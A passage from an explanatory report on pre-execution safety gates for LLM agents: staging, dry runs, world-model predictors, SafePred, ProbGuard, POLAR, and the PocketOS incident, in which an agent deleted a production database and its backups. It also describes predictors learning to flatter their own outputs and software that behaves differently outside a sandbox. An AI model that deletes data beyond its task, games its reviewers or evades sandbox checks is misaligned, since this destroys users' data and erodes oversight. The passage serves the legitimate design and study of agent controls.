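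The slowdown was small. Large files were read and written at within about 2% of the speed of an ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files after a realistic session took an extra 3.5 seconds.

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, more than four times CAPER's figure. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is good evidence for using an approver other than the agent that proposed the action. But the comparison is not a fair measure of YoloFS as a whole, because Wu and colleagues judged the files before the user's final review, when some users would have caught the damage.

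*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging from files to messages and other outward actions. It keeps file changes in a temporary version of the workspace and holds emails, chat messages and similar actions in an outbox. At the end of a task, it checks the whole set against its rules and either commits everything or discards the file changes and cancels the messages. Checking the whole set can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read a log containing a password, summarize the log and post the summary in a company chat, which could leak the password.

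One of Cordon's rules sets a fixed limit on the number of deletions it observes. In a test case, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change, so an ordinary sandbox could have permitted the command. Cordon recorded the deletions without applying them and cancelled the task because they exceeded the limit. The shop could do the same for its customer table if it had a staging system for databases. An outbox would also let code count an email's recipients before the email is sent.

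Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped all of them before the commit. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five only after the harm. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which favours Cordon. A system that refused everything would also have passed, as in Khan's benchmark, so they also ran two sets of ordinary tasks. The agent's success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one set, and 100% either way on the other.

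Staging covers only what the system can hold back. Cordon rejects tools whose effects it cannot describe, or records that those effects have crossed its boundary. To save time, its prototype also leaves some large folders, including `.git`, out of its snapshots. In project A, it could therefore report the lost source code but miss the lost Git history.

### Effects outside the sandbox and changes between runs

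A rollback restores only what the snapshot contains, so Wu and colleagues turn the network off, but this also hides some effects. Suppose the shop's agent sends its DELETE command to a database on another server. In CAPER's container the connection would fail, and the effects report would show the attempted connection but not the number of rows affected. With the network on, the dry run would delete 5,000 real customer records. To observe the effect safely, the shop would have to put a copy of the database inside the sandbox, which would add expense and privacy risks.

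Wu and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a placeholder answer, so the approver could see what the command tried to send. But the command might behave differently after a placeholder than after a real answer, so anything it did next would be less certain. CAPER also covers only shell commands. If the agent edits a file through a separate tool, that edit doesn't pass through the sandbox.

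A command observed in the sandbox may have different effects the next time it runs, because they can depend on the date, a random number or the machine. If a system tests a command in a copy and then repeats it on the real system, the real effects may therefore differ from the approved ones. CAPER avoids this by keeping the results of the run it observed, but an approved command can still leave behind a script that does damage later. CAPER's approver is instructed to look for such delayed effects. Deceptive software might also avoid causing harm until it is outside the sandbox, and neither of CAPER's benchmarks includes software that adapts to CAPER in this way.

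### The gap in time between dry run and execution

A dry run's result can also be correct at first but out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose the shop has fixed its command so that it tests the date of the last order. Its code counts 200 matching rows and passes the action to a human reviewer. While the reviewer is at lunch, a colleague imports 3,000 old customer records from another shop. Once approved, the command deletes 3,200 rows, even though the code had checked an accurate, measured count against the cap.

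Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for LLM agents as a gap between a step that reads or validates the state and a later step that acts on it, during which something else can change that state. An attacker can exploit the gap, and a colleague can cause the same error by accident. A later survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarizes that paper's results. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the check and the action into one tool reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. The survey also cites work that found the problem common in ten open-source web-browsing agents, because a page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

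One remedy is to give the data a version number and refuse the action if the number has changed. As Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, this also blocks actions that are still safe. Their example is an agent that plans to publish a dataset that has passed validation. A routine update to the audit record and a failed validation both change the version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe. A version check stops the agent in both cases, whereas a check of the facts that matter, made at the moment of writing, stops it only after the failed validation. In the shop, a version check on the customer table would refuse the deletion whenever anyone corrected a phone number.

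Althoubi measured how much damage a small change can do in another setting, editing program files. An agent may specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If somebody inserts a line near the top of the file before the edit arrives, the edit lands in the wrong place. In Althoubi's tests, such shifts silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace caused no silent corruption when the program refused missing or ambiguous matches. The program checked for the quoted text at the moment of writing, so if the text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

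Staging systems can widen the gap, because changes may wait hours for a commit while other people keep working. YoloFS gives each agent a separate view of the files and leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools. Cordon lists the planned changes just before a commit and makes them permanent only if the list still matches the staged state.

For the shop, a database transaction can close the gap. The code starts a transaction, runs the DELETE command and reads the number of deleted rows from the database. If the number is below 500, the code commits the deletion, and otherwise it cancels it:

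```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order_date < '2019-10-01';
-- code reads the number of deleted rows
-- below 500: COMMIT
-- 500 or more: ROLLBACK
```

The cap then tests the same deletion that will take effect, including any records that arrived in the meantime. This works well when code decides in a fraction of a second. If a person has to decide, it may take an hour, during which the database would typically prevent anyone else from changing the affected records.

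## How accurately models predict the effects of actions

To predict what the shop's DELETE command would do, a model needs information about how the tool behaves and about the current state of the database, which here means how many customers signed up before October 2019. DELETE removes whole rows and, depending on how the database is set up, may also remove the orders and addresses linked to them. To estimate the harm, the model also has to predict later effects. For instance, if last week's orders lose their customers, the warehouse may have no address for the parcels.

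Language models tend to be accurate about how common tools work, because their training text contains many manuals and examples. That text can't contain the current number of rows in a particular shop's table, so a model can account for the current state only if its prompt describes it. Later effects are even harder to predict, because they also depend on what the agent and other people do next.

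### World models

A *world model* forecasts the next state of an environment after an action. ToolEmu, published in 2024, was an early use of this idea with LLM agents. It used a language model to simulate the tools' outputs, so researchers could look for risky behaviour without connecting the agent to real accounts. The outputs only had to be plausible, since an agent that empties an imaginary mailbox might empty a real one too. A gate, however, needs a correct prediction for the particular mailbox the agent is about to act on.

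*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two world models trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. Each is a text generator of this form:

predicted result = f(instructions and starting state, earlier actions and results, proposed action)

The Qwen team tested 16 models, including these two, on 2,170 cases in which the real result was known. Another language model compared each prediction with the real result and rated it from 1 to 5 for format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and completeness. The team scaled the average to a maximum of 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came first with 58.71, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 58.25. On terminal commands, the Qwen model scored 57.73 and GPT-5.4 scored 53.69. These scores are average ratings, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Factual correctness received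 the lowest ratings of the five qualities.

The scoring was also lenient about what existed before the session, which matters most to a gate. A prediction had to match exactly where the result followed from the session itself, as when a command prints a given word. For existing details such as installed software versions, a plausible answer was enough, because a simulator cannot know them. The number of old customers in a table was probably treated the same way, so a prediction of 200 rows might have scored as well as the true 5,000. This leniency is reasonable for building practice environments, but a prediction that far off would be useless for enforcing a cap on deleted rows.

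During training, the model also learned to praise its own output, for example by adding that an operation had completed successfully, because such statements raised its ratings. The Qwen team countered this with automatic checks and stricter scoring. A predictor trained against a reviewing model could learn to praise its own output in the same way, and a gate would then receive predictions that falsely make actions look safe.

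More information helps the predictor only if it is relevant to the action's outcome. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt. A fixed summary can then include irrelevant details and omit the fact that determines the outcome. A predictor for the shop might receive descriptions of 40 tables but not the number of rows that match the command.

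Predictions can also be systematically too optimistic. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of games against opponents. When the models had no information about the opponents' moves, plans looked more successful in simulation than when replayed in the real game. When the agent chose the candidate action with the best predicted outcome, adding more candidates increased the predicted gain but not the real one. Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes favours those whose dangers the predictor has missed. A gate that sends an action back for revision until its predicted effects look safe could have the same bias.

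### How SafePred turns predictions into decisions

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate built around a world model for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the motivating example, an agent has to get a Python project running and changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project now works, so a check of the immediate result finds nothing wrong. Later, the package manager and other system services fail because they need the old version.

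SafePred's predictor therefore describes two kinds of consequence in ordinary language. The short-term prediction covers visible changes on the screen, such as a dialog opening. The long-term prediction covers whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something that is hard to undo. The predictor doesn't simulate every later step, because Chen and colleagues consider such step-by-step forecasts unreliable. It then lists the safety rules the action would break, and code turns the list into a risk score. In outline:

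```
repeat, up to a maximum number of attempts:
    action = propose(task, screen, plan)
    soon, later, broken_rules = predict(action, screen, task,

rules, recent_steps, plan)
    risk = score(broken_rules)
    if risk <= limit:
        run(action)
        stop
    advice = explain(soon, later, broken_rules)
    plan = revise(plan, advice)
```

If the risk is above the limit, the agent receives advice about the action and revises its overall plan before trying again. In one case, the predictor forecast that an agent would type a made-up password into an administrator prompt. The advice led the agent to stop and wait for a person to enter the real password.

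As in Khan's gate, the limit is fixed, but the score depends on the model's prediction. In a published example of the predictor's output, the model itself gives a risk score of 0.8.

Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains tasks in office programs, code editors and the operating system. Some of these tasks include planted instructions, and in others the agent may cause harm on its own. WASP contains web tasks with planted instructions. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the predictor was Qwen3-Max.

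The evaluation uses three measures, each a percentage of tasks. Compliance is the share in which the agent kept to the safety rules, as judged by a language model. Success is the share the agent completed. The third measure is the share that were both compliant and successful, so an agent can't score well on it by doing nothing. The comparison included a general safety instruction, a list of rules in the agent's prompt, and HarmonyGuard, an earlier system that checks the agent's output against rules without predicting later consequences.

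| Safeguard | OS-Harm: compliance | OS-Harm: success | OS-Harm: both | WASP: compliance | WASP: success | WASP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| Safety instruction | 95.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| List of rules | 92.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.9 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

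SafePred came first on every measure, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without it. But the gain was largest on WASP, where the danger is an instruction already visible on the page, which a guard can often recognize without forecasting anything.

The 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks are a better test of foresight. With SafePred, compliance on these tasks rose from 41 (93.2%) to all 44, so the evidence that its forecasts prevent delayed harm consists of three tasks. The reported success rate of 35.0% doesn't correspond to any whole number of tasks out of 44, and it is identical to the figure for the full benchmark. Subtracting the short-term tasks from the totals leaves 11 successes (25.0%), compared with 10 without a safeguard. With the general safety instruction, the agent also complied on all 44 tasks but completed only one.

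Chen and colleagues also had several guards label each step of recorded WASP sessions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and a safety model from OpenAI that makes no forecasts 89.4%. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps, and the OpenAI model 2.5%. Predicting consequences made little difference on this test. The test measured only the labels, so it doesn't show how often the predicted screens or later effects occurred.

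SafePred increased the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task and roughly tripled the running time. It also needed a capable predictor. When the predictor was a small model trained to imitate larger ones, compliance was 94% and the success rate was 23%, only one point higher than with no safeguard.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used SafePred's style of prediction but varied how much the predictions constrained the agent. In one setting, the agent had no predictor. In another, it could consult a predictor but was free to ignore its output. In the strictest setting, a gate checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted risk was too high.

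Four agents were tested on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office workflows with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. The model running each agent also predicted the effects of its actions. Safety and task completion were each scored from 0 to 100. The safety score starts at 100 and loses points for violations, while the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

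| Agent | Safety: no predictor | Safety: optional advice | Safety: enforced gate | Completion: no predictor | Completion: optional advice | Completion: enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

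The enforced gate made all four agents safer in this test, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but optional advice made two of them less safe. Zhao and colleagues conclude that relying more on predictions doesn't steadily improve safety, which is true of the sequence from no predictor to advice to gate. The results are still encouraging for someone deciding whether to install a gate for office work, although the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as the agent alone and two of the agents completed noticeably less of their work.

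The pattern was the same with other predictors. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and either Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, optional advice lowered the safety score by about 5 or 6 points and the gate raised it by about 3 or 4. In these comparisons, Zhao and colleagues also remeasured the agent without a predictor, and its safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.7 points in the main test is not much larger than that 2-point variation.

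The gate had mixed results on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The most useful measure is the share of all runs in which the agent completed the task and passed confirmed safety checks. With the gate, this share rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and fell slightly for the other two models.

One household result suggests caution about differences of this size. GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe successes was 27.5% without the predictor and 22.0% with it available. The model never used the predictor, so the predictions cannot have caused the drop. Either having another tool available changed its behaviour, or a difference of about five points can arise by chance.

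When agents did ask for advice in the office workflows, they changed their next action in 88% to 95% of cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. In three detailed examples, the predictor reported zero risk and the agent went ahead with the action it had already prepared. One of these actions was a compliance filing for which the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

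*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often as they made more calls to a world model. This doesn't prove that the calls lowered success, because an agent may ask for more predictions when a task is difficult. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that access to a prediction is not enough.

### Accuracy over several steps

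Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the agents' use of them. They stopped recorded sessions partway through and asked seven models whether a particular action would be risky. The *horizon* is that action's position counting from the stopping point. Horizon 1 is the agent's next action and horizon 2 is the one after it, up to horizon 6 for office workflows and 3 for household tasks.

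Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version with personal details and then confirms that it has finished. Counting from the start, only the publishing step, at horizon 3, is risky. The confirmation at horizon 4 counts as safe even though the personal details are already public, because each label describes one action and not the accumulated harm.

The ordinary measure of accuracy can hide poor performance on such a test, because most actions are harmless. Take an invented example with 100 actions, 10 of them risky. A predictor flags four actions, and three of these really are risky:

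- Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is (3 + 89) / 100 = 92%.
- Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 3 / 4 = 75%.
- Recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor catches, is 3 / 10 = 30%.

This predictor is 92% accurate but misses seven out of ten risky actions. Recall matters most for a gate, because the gate may miss any risky action that the predictor doesn't flag. Low precision makes the gate block safe actions.

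Zhao and colleagues add a fourth measure, risk consistency, to check whether a model has found the right danger. It is the share of actions marked as risky by either the model or the benchmark for which the two agree on at least one broken rule. The example has 11 such actions, of which ten are real risks and one is a false alarm. If the model names a correct rule for two of its three catches, its risk consistency is 2 / 11, or 18%.

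In the tests, several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many risky actions, and for several of them recall and risk consistency dropped sharply after horizon 1. In the office workflows, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later horizon than at horizon 1, regardless of the rules it received or the method it used. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly, and some models recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

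Having the model predict each intermediate step did not reliably help. In this method, the model predicts the next action and its result, then predicts the following step from its own prediction. At horizon 6, with the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate with this method than with a direct judgment, but it caught fewer of the risky actions. Choosing a predictor by accuracy alone would therefore have meant using the worse method for a gate.

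To make a prediction at horizon 6, the model also has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. The recorded session contains only one of many possible continuations, so a sensible forecast can still count as wrong. A gate that checks every action just before it runs mostly needs horizon 1, where the models did better. It needs longer forecasts for actions like the Python change, which cause damage later even if the agent makes no further mistake.

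### What agents do with a prediction

A correct prediction can fail to prevent harm if the agent doesn't act on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the predictor's output in the enforced gate. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score then rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

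Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains need not come from the content of a prediction. But this version kept the predictor's judgment of whether an action was risky and removed only the explanation and advice, so the gate could still block risky actions even though the agent no longer learned how to fix them. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the unrelated text lowered both safety and completion, so the explanation seemed to matter for that agent's safety.

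Another version reversed the judgment, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 90.1 for safety, higher than with the real predictions, but only 13.7 for completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Safety scores were high because most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of what an agent tries and leaves it few chances to break rules.

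Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with the observed results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made almost no difference to the other two agents. The benefit was less consistent than in the CAPER experiments, where observed effects removed nearly all the false blocks. Agents still broke rules later in the task, even with a correct report on each action.

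A predictor can rate the same danger differently on a second attempt. In a household simulation, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor suggested switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again with the strip still live. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the unchanged limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring made the hazard manageable. The gate allowed the action, and the safety check failed.

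### How the two sets of results fit together

The large gains reported in *SafePred* conflict less than they seem to with Zhao and colleagues' finding that predictive safeguards don't always help. SafePred is an enforced gate, and an enforced gate also raised the safety score of every agent in Zhao and colleagues' office workflows. Most of their discouraging results come from optional advice, which SafePred doesn't use, and from household tasks, which *SafePred* didn't test.

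Differences in the agents' abilities probably explain much of the difference in completed tasks. GPT-4o finished only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks on its own, so advice from a stronger model could help it complete more tasks and also avoid harm. The newer agents in the office workflows already had completion scores between 84 and 90, so they had less room to improve with advice, and interruptions could lower their scores more.

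Both studies also suggest that a block can keep an agent safe without a good explanation, but that the agent often needs the explanation to find another way to finish the task. When Chen and colleagues removed the advice about individual actions, compliance on the long-term tasks stayed at 100%, but success fell to 15.9%. Unrelated text had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-27B.

The remaining disagreement is about long-term prediction. Chen and colleagues argue that it is SafePred's main advantage. Without it, compliance and success on the long-term tasks fell to the same levels as with no safeguard, a drop of three tasks in compliance and one in success. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions directly on recorded sessions and found that several models predicted poorly beyond the next action. Their evidence is stronger on this question, but it may understate how useful a predictor is for actions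 whose later effects don't depend on what the agent does next.

### Learning from past runs

A predictor doesn't have to be a language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate risk from records of what an agent did before. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state. The program then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state:

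probability of moving from A to B = moves from A to B / all moves from A

In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times. The estimated probability of this change is 31 / 184, or about 17%. Such estimates together form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen limit.

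In household tests, asking the agent to reconsider when the probability was too low reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. In driving simulations, warnings came as early as 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a setting that gave no false alarms.

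These probabilities come from counts, so they don't depend on a language model's guess about the future. But the counts come from past runs, which may not include a new kind of action. Wang and colleagues add a small constant for moves that are possible but unrecorded, so that the program doesn't treat them as impossible. The constant doesn't measure how dangerous such a move would be. If a cleanup agent had only ever deleted small groups of old records, its history would be a poor guide to the first command that matched 5,000. The expert must also have included the relevant fact, because a monitor that tracks the stove and the agent's location won't detect an open window.

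### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's production database, the live data those companies depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

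According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, it found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. The access token it used came from an unrelated file and carried far more authority than the task required. In nine seconds, one request deleted the volume and the backups stored on it.

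When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. The agent wrote this reply, which Crane calls a confession, after the outcome was known, and a model can write a convincing account of a mistake without access to what caused it. Nothing else in the published accounts shows that the agent made this assumption when it sent the request. It may not have considered which environment the deletion would affect.

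Accounts of the damage also differ, partly because they were given on different days. Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, lists significant data loss. But according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway said it had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane also said the data had been restored. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, though Crane's customers had still spent a Saturday handing out cars without their booking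 records.

What would a dry run have reported? No gate of Khan's kind checked the request, so the answer is a counterfactual. The request contained the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, but not the name of an environment. Suppose the predictor had known that the agent was working in staging and had made the assumption that the agent later described. It might have filled in Khan's form like this:

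```
predicted effects:  deletes one staging volume;
                    production is not affected
items affected:     1
irreversibility:    2
```

The assumption would lead to a low score, because a team can usually recreate test data. With the threshold at 4, the cap would have allowed the request. A reviewer with the same information would have had no reason to connect the volume with production.

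The same predictor might instead have scored every volume deletion a 5, as Khan's predictor did for both deletions it scored. The cap would then have blocked the request and prevented the damage, but it would also have blocked the deletion of a volume that really belonged only to staging, because the score would not have depended on the environment.

Counting the affected volumes would not have separated the two cases either, because the request affected one volume in both. The gate needed to check which services used that volume and where its backups were. If code had looked this up at Railway and blocked the deletion of anything attached to production, the predictor's assumption would not have mattered.

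The predictor could also have been wrong about how the tool behaved. Abdelwahab explains that a volume deleted through Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. A model that had learned how the website worked might have wrongly predicted that PocketOS could undo the deletion. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API that same week, so the same prediction would have been right a few days later.

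## Scoring irreversibility and choosing the blocking threshold

When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API, deleting a volume became easier to undo, although the volume held as much data as before. How hard an action is to undo is only one part of how dangerous it is:

- *Irreversibility* is the difficulty of restoring the state that existed before the action.
- *Severity* is the harm to each person or item affected.
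- *Scale* is the number of people or items affected.
- *Likelihood* is the probability that the action does harm at all.

People often run these together, and models may do the same, as Khan's predictor perhaps did with the maintenance email.

### Why one score is not enough

Four actions that the shop's agent might take show how far the quantities can differ.

| Action | Irreversibility | Severity | Scale | Likelihood of harm |
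|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email customers about planned maintenance | Complete | Very low | 50 people | Low |
| Delete customer records that a tested backup also holds | Low | High for each lost record | 5,000 records | High if the command tests the wrong date |
| Pay an invoice, with a right to a refund | Low, apart from fees and delay | Moderate | One payment | Depends on whether the invoice is correct |
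| Post the database password on a public website | Complete once somebody has copied it | High | One password, but every record behind it | High |

Nobody can recall the email, but it hardly matters. The deletion would be a disaster without the backup, but with it the shop loses an hour or two. The backup must be tested, because many people discover that a backup doesn't work only when they try to restore from it. The shop can change the password in a minute, which stops anyone from using the old one, but it can't retrieve records that a stranger has already downloaded.

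Suppose a cap refuses any action with a score of 4 or 5. If the score measures irreversibility, the cap blocks the harmless email and passes the deletion. Scoring severity instead reverses both results, so the cap blocks the deletion even when the command is correct and the backup is good. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because the email might get a 5 for irreversibility and a 1 for severity, and the deletion a 1 and a 5. Both would then average 3, and no threshold could separate them.

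A single score also doesn't show how to reduce the risk. A fresh backup makes an action easier to reverse, a smaller batch reduces its scale, and checking the command again can show whether it is a mistake. A developer who sees only a 3 can't tell which of these would help. Code can often count the records and check the date of the last backup, but somebody has to estimate the likelihood of a mistake. If a model combines all three factors into one score, it also ends up estimating values that code could have measured.

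The harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mixes three of the quantities. A 0 is a fully reversible change to local files, a 7 is production-level harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic used this scale to grade past sessions, along with a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This is a reasonable way to sort incidents, but a cap based on the harm scale would have the same flaw as Khan's score, since both of the shop's deletions would probably get a 7.

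### Undo, compensation and damage confinement

An early proposal for agents relied on reversing mistakes instead of predicting them. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested letting an agent act first and having a person check the result, on the grounds that people can judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it. This is safe only if the person can reverse a bad result, so GoEX, their program for running agents' actions, includes an undo feature. For example, such a program could keep a copy of an email before deleting it.

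For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues proposed *damage confinement*, which means limiting in advance how much harm an agent can do. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them. The right limit depends on how much risk the user will accept. Someone might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but still not give the agent access to their bank account. A hard cap is a form of damage confinement that uses a numerical limit instead of a permission.

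Undo can be less complete than it looks. One of Patil and colleagues' examples is deleting a Slack message after sending it, but recipients may already have read it.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them, and allows for partial remedies.

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
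| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | No action restores the earlier state, but one can make the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment; deleting unique data without a backup |

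(Programmers normally use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect however often it runs.)

This scheme classes a sent email as compensable. That fits a maintenance notice with the wrong date, which a second email can correct, but not an email that sends one customer's medical details to another. Similarly, the shop's DELETE command is irreversible without a backup and close to reversible with one. A fixed class for each tool is therefore too coarse for a gate, which also has to check the action's content and the current state.

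Zhai and colleagues argue that better tools can make a completed action easier to reverse, but a better model or planner can't. The shop could replace its delete tool with one that marks a customer as deleted and erases the record 30 days later. Most of the agent's deletions would then be reversible during those 30 days. Railway's delay works the same way.

### POLAR's calculated reversibility score

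*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate, also called POLAR, that calculates irreversibility in code. A person first writes notes on every tool that can change something, stating how another action could undo the change. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR looks up the notes, checks any conditions against the current database and tries to assemble a sequence of actions that would reverse the call. Each step in the sequence has a score *w* between 0 and 1, which is the confidence that the person who wrote the note assigned to that step.

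| Relation in the notes | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Two tools that undo each other | w |
| Bounded reversal | Changing the baggage on a booking, while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with loss | Changing a flight, at the cost of a fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | Using up a single-use certificate | 0 |
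| External effect | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. Suppose the note on changing flights has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the call passes. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would refuse the call.

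No language model takes part in this decision, and every refusal has a specific reason that a developer can check. But POLAR never runs the reversing actions, so a passing score doesn't prove that they would work. The score also depends on the person who wrote the notes, much as the Terraform score depends on whoever chose the weights. If the notes omit that a tool also sends an email, POLAR could approve a call that nobody can undo.

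Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six agents on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a phone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. They compared it with no gate and with a critic, a language model that normally reviewed each proposed change in two calls. They measured the average reward for completing tasks correctly.

| Setting | Agents that did better with POLAR than with no gate | Agents that did better with POLAR than with the critic |
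|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retailer | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Phone company | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Some of these differences are tiny. Kang and colleagues also print an older prompt that asks a model to answer with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". The critic in these results worked differently, so they don't show how POLAR compares with that prompt.

The retail results show the danger of blocking on irreversibility alone. The average reward for one agent, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 without a gate to 0.213 with POLAR. POLAR blocked this agent's calls to return delivered goods more often than any other call, because returns are classed as external effects in the notes. Customers routinely ask for returns, which are legitimate even though they are hard to undo. Many of these refusals were probably false blocks, although Kang and colleagues did not label them as harmful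 or harmless.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the calculation. In a further test with one agent, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline notes contain none, so it blocked nearly every change, yet the agent's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR used all the usual relations. A weak agent may make so many wrong changes that blocking almost everything helps. Reward also does not measure prevented harm, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

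In the airline tasks, the threshold strongly affected how many decisions passed. Among logged decisions where POLAR had found at least one way to reverse the call, all passed at a threshold of 0.50, 36.6% at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85. In the retail tasks, all such decisions passed at 0.85 but only 48.9% at 0.90. The scores take only a few distinct values, so a small change in the threshold can have no effect or block a whole type of action. Kang and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.80 and did not measure which value works best.

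### Deriving a threshold from costs

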